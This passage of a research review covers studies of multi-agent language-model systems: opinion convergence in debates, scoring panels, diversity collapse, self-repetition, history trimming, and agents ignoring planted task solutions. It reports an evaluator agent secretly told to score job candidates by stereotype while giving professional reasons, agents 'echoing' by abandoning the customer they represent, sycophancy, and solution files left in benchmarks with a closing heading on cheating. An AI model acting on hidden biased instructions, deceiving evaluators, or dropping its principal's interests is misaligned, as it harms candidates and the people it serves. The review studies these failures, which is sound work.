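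The solo agents' variance fell by 44%, with nearly all of the drop between the first two rounds. Some of this early drop may come from the prompts, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. The groups also lost variance early, with about two-thirds of their total loss occurring by round 2, but they continued to lose it in later rounds.

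In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The balanced groups would have met near neutral if agents simply averaged what they read, as people do in Morris DeGroot's 1974 model. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups but fell to 0.60 in the solo runs, so discussion did more than speed up an existing drift. The scoring model's bias towards extreme labels doesn't explain the loss of variety, because 98 groups also had less variety than their solo reference when measured by the stances agents declared for themselves.

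The model's leanings may help determine which side wins. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separated the effect of interaction from three biases: towards the model's default stance, towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and towards the stance of the agent that speaks first. Opinions in the dialogues tended to converge quickly on a shared end point, and fine-tuning a model on strongly opinionated statements moved that point. Fadel and colleagues did not compare the side their groups settled on with the model's default.

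The effect of the network is much less certain than the effect of talking. Only the difference between the full and small-world networks was statistically clear, and not when the team used the agents' declared stances. Agents also read very different amounts in these two networks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since agents in the block network read only slightly more than those in the small-world network and ended closer to the full network. Some of these differences may come from the particular graphs used, because each random seed had only one small-world graph and one block graph.

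### Three attempts to slow it down

Fadel and colleagues then tried three strategies that change what agents read or how they reply.

With *Private Anchor*, each agent writes a private reply that no other agent reads, and then a public one. The prompt for the public reply tells the agent to rely on its own view and states the agent's self-trust as a percentage, from 75 to 95.

*Role-Grounding Reasoning* makes each agent begin its reasoning with an observation from its role's everyday concerns. The prompt adds that the number of people who agree is never a reason.

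*Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* (OBMRD) changes much more. It merges near-duplicate messages, sorts the rest by side, and repeats recent arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. An agent that has held the same non-neutral stance for two rounds receives an argument for the opposite side. Every agent also answers twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and it then moves by the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose the baker's stance on the wall is "leans against". If it answers "leans for" in one order and "neutral" in the other, its new stance is "neutral". If either answer is still "leans against", its stance stays the same.

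| Strategy | Variance in round 10 | Runs more varied than with no strategy | Average round by which half the variance had gone | One-sided runs that lost more than solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 2.8 | 53 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.9 | 46 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.6 | 47 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 4.0 | 5 |

Among runs that lost half their variance, each strategy delayed the loss by about one round on average. But by round 10, 84 to 91 of the 108 runs under each strategy had lost half their variance, compared with 105 without a strategy.

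A remedy that weakens the pull of other agents' messages but leaves the loop in place should delay convergence. A group that keeps 60% of its variance after each exchange falls below half after two exchanges. If a remedy raises the figure to 75%, this takes three. After nine exchanges, the two groups have about 1% and 8% of their original variance left, so most of the advantage has gone. Private Anchor's gain did shrink, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.066 in round 10, as did Role-Grounding Reasoning's, from 0.105 to 0.074. OBMRD's gain stayed at about 0.11, perhaps because it blocks many changes outright and keeps bringing back the losing side. The team tested OBMRD only as a package, so it is unclear which part was responsible.

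Private Anchor mainly delayed convergence in public. The agents' private replies lost half their variance as early as those of agents with no strategy, although they ended somewhat more varied.

Role-Grounding Reasoning made agents' roles easier to recognise but did less to keep their opinions varied. In ordinary group discussions, a classifier correctly identified an agent's role, such as nurse or accountant, from its round-10 text 18% of the time, when chance was 16%. With Role-Grounding Reasoning, accuracy rose to 74%, but the runs in which roles became easier to recognise did not clearly keep more variance.

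These remedies could also make agents worse at changing their minds for good reasons. Under OBMRD, an agent persuaded by a flood warning in only one of the two orderings would keep its existing stance. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of arguments, and they acknowledge that a strategy might only make agents less responsive. That harm can't be detected on questions with no right answer. Their simplest advice, which avoids the problem for panels of checkers, is to collect every agent's judgement before any of them reads another's.

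### Panels that settle on a score

The panels in Ganesh and colleagues' experiments had work to assess. In each of five rounds, every member gave a score and comments, and the system passed the results to the whole panel. Writing r̄(t) for the panel's mean score in round t, the team defined three trends:

| Trend | Condition |
|---|---|
| Conformity | The variance of the members' scores is lower in round t + 1 than in round t |
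| Polarisation | r̄(t + 1) is closer to its nearest end of the scale than r̄(t) was |
| Inertia | \|r̄(t + 2) − r̄(t + 1)\| < \|r̄(t + 1) − r̄(t)\| |

Suppose four code reviewers use a scale from 1 to 5, and their mean score goes from 3.0 to 3.8, then 4.1, then 4.2. The panel polarises, since its mean moves closer to 5, and it shows inertia, since each change is smaller than the last (0.8, then 0.3, then 0.1). Ganesh and colleagues found both trends across code, hiring and peer review, and inertia was the stronger. The last change in the mean was typically less than about a fifth of the first.

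None of these trends is a fault in itself. If the programmer agent fixes the code between rounds, the reviewers' scores should rise, converge and settle, and a panel that has rightly settled also shows inertia. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from what the panels approved.

In the coding test, one agent wrote programs from 280 prompts designed to invite security flaws, and four reviewers sent back comments. Discussion cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers scored at 3 or above, some kinds of flaw, including unsafe web redirects, became more common over the rounds, and several of these kinds were the same across models. Part of this increase came from the reviewers' rising scores, which let more flawed programs past the threshold, but it is still a failure for anyone who installs whatever the panel approves.

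In the peer-review test, panels assessed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gap in average score between the most and least favoured research areas widened over the rounds, and different models favoured the same areas. But papers in some areas may really have been weaker, and if so, a panel that became more decisive would also widen the gap.

For the hiring test, Ganesh and colleagues generated 200 job descriptions with matching résumés. They made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which signalled gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, one of the four evaluator agents had hidden instructions to score candidates by stereotype while giving purely professional reasons. The other evaluators' scores took on the same bias, which persisted after the team removed the instructions.

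This is unsurprising given the loop, because removing an agent's instructions does not remove the assessments it has already written. The other evaluators had read plausible criticism of a candidate's career and had probably worked it into their own comments.

This comes closer to testing response to change than the inertia measure does, because the source of the bias disappeared partway through. However, the evaluators weren't told and had no way of knowing that a colleague had been biased, so they didn't ignore any information. A fuller test would tell one panel about the bias and compare it with an otherwise identical panel that wasn't told.

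Using one Qwen model, Ganesh and colleagues also varied when the biased instructions appeared. The instructions affected the final scores far more when they appeared early than when they appeared later, which the researchers attribute to the panel's growing inertia. However, early influence also has more rounds in which to spread, so it could have a larger effect even if the panel were just as easy to influence at the end.

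Repeating the work with new random seeds did not prevent these failures. Neither did mixing models, though two of the three tests of mixing were limited because all the reviewers shared a model. In the coding test, the four reviewers used one model and the programmer used another. In the peer review test, only the author and the agent summarising the discussion used different models. In the hiring panels, each evaluator used a different model, and the bias still spread.

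### Leaders, blind writing and group size

A group can have a lively discussion and still produce the same result as every other group. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had each group of agents discuss a research topic and write one proposal, then measured the variety among 50 proposals from 50 separate groups.

Groups of agents playing early-career researchers without a leader had a Vendi score (the effective number of distinct proposals) of 8.08. Teams of experts from different fields scored only 4.65, and groups under a senior leader scored about as low. Seniority alone doesn't explain this, since senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones when they talked as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower diversity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. The expert teams' proposals scored slightly higher for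 quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but these ratings came from a language model.

Adding agents brought little extra variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which means the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The fall per agent is less striking than it looks, because each group writes one proposal whatever its size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

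Chen and colleagues also varied what each agent read. Groups whose members first wrote alone, a technique from research on human meetings, started with the most varied ideas. Groups that split into subgroups regained variety midway and kept criticising one another for longer. The benefit depended on the model. Subgroups seemed to reduce variety with OpenAI's o1-mini, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in a narrow range under every arrangement tested.

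Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Each agent gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's context lists its last five encounters. That allows only 1,365 possible histories, so the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every history and could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again.

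Nearly every population agreed on a single word, but because the game rewards agents for matching, this is not similarity bias. Larger populations were more likely to choose the same word as each other. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet 60% of populations of three agents settled on "African", as did 72% of populations of ten, 98% of populations of 100, and all populations of 1,000.

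In a small population, the word that happens to succeed more often early on takes over, but in a large one these chance differences average out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome. An agent with such a bias might pick either word equally often when it has no history, but return to one of them slightly more often after mixed results. Interaction can even reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

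The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the dynamics with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term removes agents whose history has just changed, and the double sum adds those whose history has just become k. Full agreement lasts only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. When Llama agents chose between the words "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so large populations went on using both even though agents gained by matching.

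### Mixed teams and distinct roles

Mixing different models can make a group of agents converge more during a discussion and still leave it more varied at the end. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) asked 48 agents to label medical statements as correct, incorrect or neither. In each round, an agent saw its neighbours' role labels and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure. When all the agents ran on one Llama model with different roles, 65% of runs began in complete agreement, so they could not converge further.

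When the team added 14 specialist versions of Llama, the most common answer started with about 70% of the agents and gained another 17 to 19 percentage points over ten rounds. The mixed groups still ended with less agreement than the single-model groups. Mixing models therefore looks harmful when judged by the increase in agreement but helpful when judged by the final level. Some of the agents may have converged on correct answers, since the statements were either true or false.

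Role labels had much less effect. They made agents running on a single model change their beliefs more, but the changes were largely back and forth and did not significantly affect overall agreement. Giving the medical model a medical role rather than a random one also had no detectable effect. The type of network changed the size of some effects but not their direction.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of difference between agents. Seven different models shared a group chat to plan a food-delivery app or a festival. Each model's prompt contained only its own neutral name and the names of the others. Two other models labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, such as leading, agreeing and giving technical detail. The average cosine similarity between two agents' behaviour profiles was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight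 copies of one Llama model.

The prompt also affected how similarly the agents behaved. Similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.77 when agents saw one another's real model names. With an empty prompt it was 0.89, so even seven different models could behave much alike.

El Kandoussi concludes that the differences emerge from interaction, because only 4% of messages showed any of the five behaviours when agents worked alone, compared with 64% in groups. But an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with, so the models may already have had different conversational habits and no occasion to show them. The main comparison is between kinds of group, so it also doesn't show that agents grew more different as they talked.

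Roles can also break down in conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent to negotiate over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. They call it "echoing" when an agent drops its role and takes on its partner's, such as when a customer starts to talk like the seller. Rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and echoing typically began after seven or eight turns. Customers did it more often than sellers, perhaps because training had given the models more practice at representing companies.

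Reasoning before replying reduced the average rate of echoing only from 38% to 33%, and an explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate it. Making agents state their role in every reply brought the rate down to about 9%, but Shekkizhar and colleagues could not test this on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so the figure isn't comparable with the overall average. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so checking only whether a deal was completed would have missed most cases of echoing.

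Echoing and converging opinions appear to be separate tendencies. An agent can keep its role as a customer, for example, while adopting the seller's opinion of the room. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the lower echoing rates, at 11.5%, but discussion reduced its variance of opinion more than that of the other two models in Fadel and colleagues' debates.

Evidence from outside the laboratory points away from convergence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and finds that individual agents remained highly diverse while the site's average content stabilised. The paper attributes the lack of consensus partly to "strong individual inertia", meaning that agents adapted very little to those they interacted with. This inertia is a property of single agents, whereas the inertia Ganesh and colleagues describe is a property of a panel's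 mean. The failure to adapt keeps Moltbook varied, but it could be a serious weakness if one agent posted a flood warning and the others did not respond to it.

Differences in measurement explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. A planning team can unanimously back one design while one agent leads, another agrees and a third supplies the technical detail. That team would have zero variance on Fadel and colleagues' measure but would be highly differentiated on El Kandoussi's. Variety can also increase at one level and decrease at another. In Chen and colleagues' groups, the ideas within a session became more varied over the rounds, but some ways of organising the groups made the final proposals more alike across sessions.

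The tasks differ too. Fadel and colleagues ask every agent the same question in each round, right after showing it the others' answers, whereas planning an app gives agents reasons to do different things. Their debates also use one small model at a time, while El Kandoussi's most varied groups use seven models. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both tasks to mixed and single-model teams, including solo runs, and scoring opinions and conversational roles in every round.

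The gauge readers can take different roles in the conversation and still fail as a panel. This happens if one agent leads the discussion and another questions its wording, but both accept the same faulty reading.

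## How agents repeat themselves from round to round

Fadel and colleagues' solo agents lost 44% of their variance even though the only messages they read were their own. A model that continues a text containing its earlier outputs is more likely to produce similar outputs. Researchers call this *self-conditioning*.

In the earlier example, the baker's scores were 3 for "open", 2 for "visit" and 0 for "leave". Suppose each entry in the list of past actions adds 0.5 to the score of the action it records. After five rounds of opening the shop, "open" has a score of 5.5, and its probability has risen from 71% to 97%. If the flood warning then adds 4 to "leave", this baker leaves only 18% of the time, compared with 67% for a baker with no history.

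Self-conditioning can also make agents differ from one another. A baker that happened to visit neighbours in its first two rounds has a score of 3 for "visit", the same as for "open", and may settle into a different routine.

### Induction heads

Attention heads, the components of a model that bring information forward from some earlier tokens, partly explain this repetition. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), drawing on work by Olsson and colleagues, gives the example of a text that reads "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

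An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which token came before, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" preceded it. The induction head then attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current one. By round 6, the baker's context might contain "Today I will open the shop" five times, so when the current token is "will", every match is at "open".

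*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested this by disabling heads just as a model began to repeat a phrase. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the repetition, but disabling a larger share brought some of it back, so other components matter too. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons", some of which detect a repeating pattern while others drive the model to reproduce it.

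Researchers disagree about where the tendency to repeat comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with explanations based on the trained network. The two may be compatible, since the paper cites evidence that repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form.

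### Three agents with nothing to do

Kong and colleagues ran the longest test of self-conditioning in conversation, which lasted 1,000 rounds. They told each of the three agents in its prompt that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action. Each agent's context held recent messages and some older ones that the harness retrieved from a long-term store. They ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

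They turned each block of ten rounds into a single embedding and measured its distance from the first block. The distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. In a separate analysis of single rounds, they described this pattern with the curve

D(t) = d∞ [1 − exp(−γ(t − 1))]

where d∞ is the final distance and γ sets how quickly the conversation approaches it. If d∞ is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the distance is 0.13 in round 11 and almost 0.20 by round 50. Curves fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted the average distance in the last 50 with a mean error of 0.06, which is informative but far from exact.

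Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse", a strong term for a distance that stops growing. The distance would also level off in a conversation that kept ranging over the same wide set of subjects. More direct measures of breadth did fall, though by very different amounts. The effective number of distinct passages among ten short ones fell from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third. In a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, the effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

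Chance would account for most of the growth in vocabulary. By round 500, an average run had used 3,572 different words, while drawing the same total number of words at random, using the run's own word frequencies, would have produced 3,382 different words. The models also remained distinguishable from one another. A classifier trained on shorter runs identified which of the five models had written a round 97% of the time, and it was no less accurate late in the conversation.

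To compare agents with people, the team gave six questions from Reddit to groups of agents and compared the first 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for agents. Among 20 passages, the effective number of distinct ones was about 11 for people and 5 for agents. Reddit threads had many more contributors, but adjusting for this reduced the gap in distance only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.126. The adjustment doesn't show whether three people would also repeat themselves if they had to talk to one another for 1,000 rounds.

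Kong and colleagues also ran a single agent that reread only its own output. The output's distance from the start rose early and then levelled off in the same way, so the pattern does not require other agents. Rereading their own output could therefore explain some of the variance that Fadel and colleagues' solo agents lost, although those agents had a persona and a question to answer.

### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

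The team then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three runs per model. The table shows how each change affected how far a conversation moved from its start and how far apart separate runs were. "No clear change" means that any difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change | Movement within a run | Distance between runs |
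|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 2 | No gain; lower for Phi-4 at 2 | No gain; lower for two of four models at 1.2 and 2 |
| Longer messages | No clear change | Lower for three of four models |
| No long-term memory | Lower, perhaps by chance | Lower |
| More varied choice of retrieved memories | No clear change | Lower for two of four models |
| Six other prompts, some with personas | No gain; lower in 3 of 22 comparisons | No gain; lower in 11 of 22 comparisons |
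| Three different models together | No clear change | Lower |
| "Uncensored" models | No clear change | Lower for one of two models |
| Steering against sycophancy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sampling that avoids recent content | No clear change | Lower |
| Training for diversity | Higher at first, then no clear gain | Higher, but with degenerate text |
| One, five or ten agents | No clear change | Lower in 5 of 11 comparisons |
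| Two other software frameworks | No clear change | Lower in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | Brief rises only | No clear change |

Moderate temperatures generally gave the most movement within a run. At a temperature of 2, many messages were fragments of unrelated words and code, so the agents had little to build on. Runs still differed at a temperature of 0, because each run gave the agents different names.

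The prompts included three abstract personas, biographies of three well-known scholars, and an instruction to treat earlier messages as a blacklist. One prompt assigned the agents research roles and told them not to converge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it lowered both measures more than any other prompt. But it also gave every run the same job, brainstorming research ideas, which would tend to make the runs resemble one another.

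In the "no long-term memory" condition, the agents lost access to the store of older messages but still read the recent ones, so it didn't test what happens without self-conditioning.

At each step, the sampling method considered 5 to 15 likely tokens and penalised those that would bring the reply closer to messages from the previous three rounds. The agents used more new words, but the average distance between runs fell from 0.214 to 0.108.

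Training for diversity rewarded a model for moving away from both its recent and its earliest messages. The training raised the distance from the first block by 0.40 but the distance from the second block by only 0.09, which could have been chance, so the model had moved away once, early on. In one of the three runs, the model ended up repeating variants of "next step" in English and Chinese.

With only three runs per model, the study could easily have missed moderate improvements. When Phi-4 ran in AutoGen, one of the two other frameworks, its average distance from the start rose by 0.20, about as much as the whole plateau in the main experiment, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence supports the claim that none of these changes reliably helped, but it doesn't rule out that some of them can.

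### Is copying the cause?

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, is an obvious possible cause of the repetition. To test this, Kong and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's internal activity when its answers matched a user's views with its activity when they didn't. They then steered the model's activity away from the direction associated with agreement during conversation. This cut its preference for agreeable answers by 58% but did not make the conversation more varied. The steering was crude, though. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model began its answer with "No". Sycophancy is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, but the 42% of the preference that remained could still contribute.

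The test of safety training is weaker because the team compared the two "uncensored" models with different models rather than with their original versions. The uncensored models were also not base models, since they had extra training to relax their refusals.

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that repetition can occur without post-training. Two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, replied to each other without instructions, and in 35 of 50 conversations they fell into repetition within 25 turns. One conversation began with train stations at night and became a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, from the grocery store to the auto parts store. Each model read only the other's output, so its own phrases came back to it in the other's replies. These models repeated whole phrases,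 whereas Kong and colleagues' agents stayed on similar subjects but used new words, so the two patterns may have different causes.

Kong and colleagues suggest that induction heads may cause this repetition. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined 759 places where a token reappeared after usually being followed by the same token earlier in the text. The four strongest induction heads gave more attention to the usual next token than to alternatives (0.214 against 0.129). The model scored the usual next token 3.92 points higher on average, which makes it about 50 times as likely at a temperature of 1.

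This shows that the heads were active, but not that they caused the narrowing. Some words usually follow others in ordinary English, and a model would favour those without copying anything. The direct test would be to disable the heads during a conversation and see whether its range of meaning widened. Copying exact sequences also doesn't obviously explain how agents can keep expressing similar ideas in new words.

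The team's compression test is more direct evidence of self-conditioning. They measured how much an earlier transcript helped to compress a later passage. A run's own history helped more than that of another run of the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time. Later text thus depended slightly more on what that conversation had already contained.

These results don't show whether the agents would have responded to change. An agent that discusses the same subjects for 1,000 rounds in an empty space has no events to respond to. The unrelated passages were not meaningful events either, and returning to the previous conversation after reading one may be sensible.

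### Simulated social-media users

Agents on a simulated social network have more to read. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) built 100 agents from tweets that real people posted during the 2020 US election. In each of ten rounds, an agent could write a post, share someone else's or do nothing. The team measured *self-similarity*, the average cosine similarity between an agent's original posts.

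When the software recommended posts that matched an agent's preferences, the agents' median self-similarity was 0.531, compared with 0.274 for the real users. When it recommended posts at random, the agents' self-similarity was closer to that of the real users. The model and the personas were the same in both conditions, so the high figure is not a fixed property of either. A preference-based feed probably adds to self-conditioning, because an agent's past choices determine what it reads next.

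The real users may also have had more reason to vary their posts, since their tweets covered six months of news, while the agents had only ten rounds and one another's posts to respond to. In both simulations, an agent's posts were about as similar to those of others in its political group as real users' posts were to those of others in theirs. The agents could therefore repeat themselves more than people do without making their political groups noticeably more uniform.

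### Repetition during tasks

Repetition is easier to judge when an agent has a goal. If it tries a locked door four times with the same result, the fourth attempt is almost certainly a mistake. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop rate of 32.0% for a small Qwen model in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. Tasks with more loops also had worse results.

Seeing an action fail can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed small models a record of a failed tool call (a request to run a piece of software). The failed call was never the model's most likely next output before the failure, but it became the most likely in a large fraction of the tests afterwards. The record contains the text of the failed call, which the model can copy. Copying also made the correct call more likely, but by less.

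This differs from *frequency bias*, the tendency to repeat whichever action is most common in the context. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) points out that earlier work on frequency bias did not isolate the effect of a record of failure. A single failure could therefore start a loop, and frequency bias could then keep it going.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader form of self-imitation called *conversational inertia*, an agent's tendency to copy its own previous replies as if they were examples of how to answer. Language models are good at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, but this ability may work against an agent when the examples are its own mistakes. Wan and colleagues found that tokens in a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. As the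 history lengthened, attention to earlier replies grew, while attention to the user's messages stayed roughly stable. Replies in a fixed format would line up like this to some extent anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that agents were copying bad decisions.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses a similar name for a model's adherence to its earlier reasoning when it receives new instructions, which is closer to unresponsiveness. Models adhered to that reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad.

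Noise may help more in a task than it did in Kong and colleagues' empty space. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), conditions with more action loops had lower success rates (r = −0.69), and the agent's perception errors were associated with fewer loops. Perhaps a false observation changes the context enough to break the pattern. The evidence is only correlational, and giving an agent false information is a risky way to keep it flexible.

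### Trimming and summarising the history

If old outputs cause repetition, removing them should reduce it. Wan and colleagues compared four ways of managing the history on eight tasks, including mazes, household chores and online shopping. The first kept everything, and the second kept only the last six rounds. The third, *clipping*, deleted all but the latest round each time the history reached 12 rounds. The fourth did the same but replaced the deleted rounds with a model-written summary.

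| Average score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Clipped | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Clipped, with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Full histories did worst on average with all three models. In the maze, clipping raised Qwen's score from 39 to 83. A clipped history averages about six rounds, the same as the fixed window, so its advantage over the window can't come from average length alone. Wan and colleagues suggest that periodically having a near-empty context lets the agent try something new. Adding summaries did not raise the average scores, which suggests that much of the benefit of summarising comes from deleting history.

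Shortening the history made some results worse, though the averages don't show it. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history than with a clipped one on household chores (62.0 against 54.5) and shopping (45.5 against 39.8). In a separate test of difficult web research, agents left with only a summary and the current observation answered before the step limit 64% of the time, compared with 29% for agents whose history had been cleared. But only 37% of those answers were right, compared with 56% for the agents with cleared histories. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. Keeping six recent rounds alongside the summary removed the problem.

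*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that a shorter history helped, in a task where models carried out many simple steps and errors in the history led to further errors. A fixed window worked in this task because each step needed only recent information. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models were affected too, but that letting a model reason before answering removed the effect.

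Clearing the history can also fail when a model always chooses its most likely token, because the same context then leads to the same failure. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* cites evidence that retries work better when the failed attempt is no longer in the context, but it also reports a test with such a model in which a clean retry was the worst option.

An agent can repeat itself because its context contains too much of its past or too little. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes the second case in a thought experiment about agents that talk once a year. Without a record of earlier years, they are likely to have the same conversation again. Summaries can also cause repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) cites a study in which repeatedly compressing an agent's context made it explore the same options again.

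Training may avoid this trade-off. *DeLoop* found that a small Qwen model proposed a tool call it had already made in 69.8% of tasks. Software that blocked the repeated call and returned the earlier result did not lower this figure (71.3%). Training the model to prefer the actions that had eventually got it out of loops reduced it to 13.6%. Wan and colleagues trained models to prefer the actions they chose with a short history over those they chose with a long one. Combined with clipping, this raised Qwen's average score from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

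In the flood town, trimming the baker's history could remove the list of past actions that kept him at the oven, but also the warning that gives him a reason to leave. If the noticeboard carries the warning only in round 6, an agent that keeps its last six rounds will have lost it by round 13, and an agent whose history is clipped at the wrong moment could lose it by round 8.

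## Whether an agent notices and acts on a change

An agent cannot respond to the flood warning if it has lost the warning from its context. It can also fail with the warning still in context, because responding takes five steps.

| Step | In the flood town |
|---|---|
| The event reaches the context | The harness copies the warning into the baker's prompt |
| The agent recognises that it matters | The baker's reasoning takes up the warning instead of passing over it |
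| The agent identifies what has changed | It works out that the bakery will be under water by evening |
| The agent revises its plan | It gives up baking and decides to leave |
| The agent acts | It leaves before evening |

An agent that completes each of the five steps 90% of the time responds to 59% of events (0.9⁵). A researcher who records only the final action can't tell which step failed, so can't tell which remedy would work. For example, a larger noticeboard won't help an agent that has read the warning but keeps baking because its context is full of records of baking.

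### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested the second step by leaving a task's complete solution where the agent would come across it. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (fixes to real software) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as managing email). In the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command and wrote in its help text that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

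Each agent attempted each task ten times. *Discovery@k* is the probability that the solution appears in the agent's context in at least one of k attempts. *Interaction@k* is the probability that the agent opens, runs or calls the solution in at least one of k attempts. If an agent does so in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team then averaged over tasks. An agent that uses the solution in 2 of 10 attempts has an interaction@1 of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 and an interaction@5 of 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The same behaviour looks rare at k = 1 and common at k = 5. A resident gets one chance to react to a flood, so the figures for k = 1 are the relevant ones here.

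| Benchmark | Found the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read the help text in 97.5% of attempts and called the command in 0.5%.

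Both columns are shares of all attempts, so dividing one by the other gives the share of discovered solutions that agents used. On Terminal-Bench, this was about 46% for gpt-oss-120b and about 63% for GLM-4.7. The paper's summary, that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, is therefore too strong for GLM-4.7 on that benchmark. But the Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of attempts, compared with 37% under the original prompt.

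Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, but its use in AppWorld stayed at or near zero. Temperature had almost no effect, as one would expect if the file ranked low among the agent's options.

More tools made agents better at their tasks and less likely to look at the solution file. In one harness, adding a file editor to the basic command line cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on SWE-Bench from 16% to 8% and raised the share of tasks it completed from 12% to 49%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts a familiar editing routine without first examining its surroundings.

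Narrow training may have a similar effect. A Command A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them at the first attempt, against 35% for a model trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%), and over ten attempts it solved slightly fewer tasks. On SWE-Bench, however, a model trained on the same kind of task, software repairs, used the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks (21% of attempts against 15%).

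### Did using the solution look like cheating?

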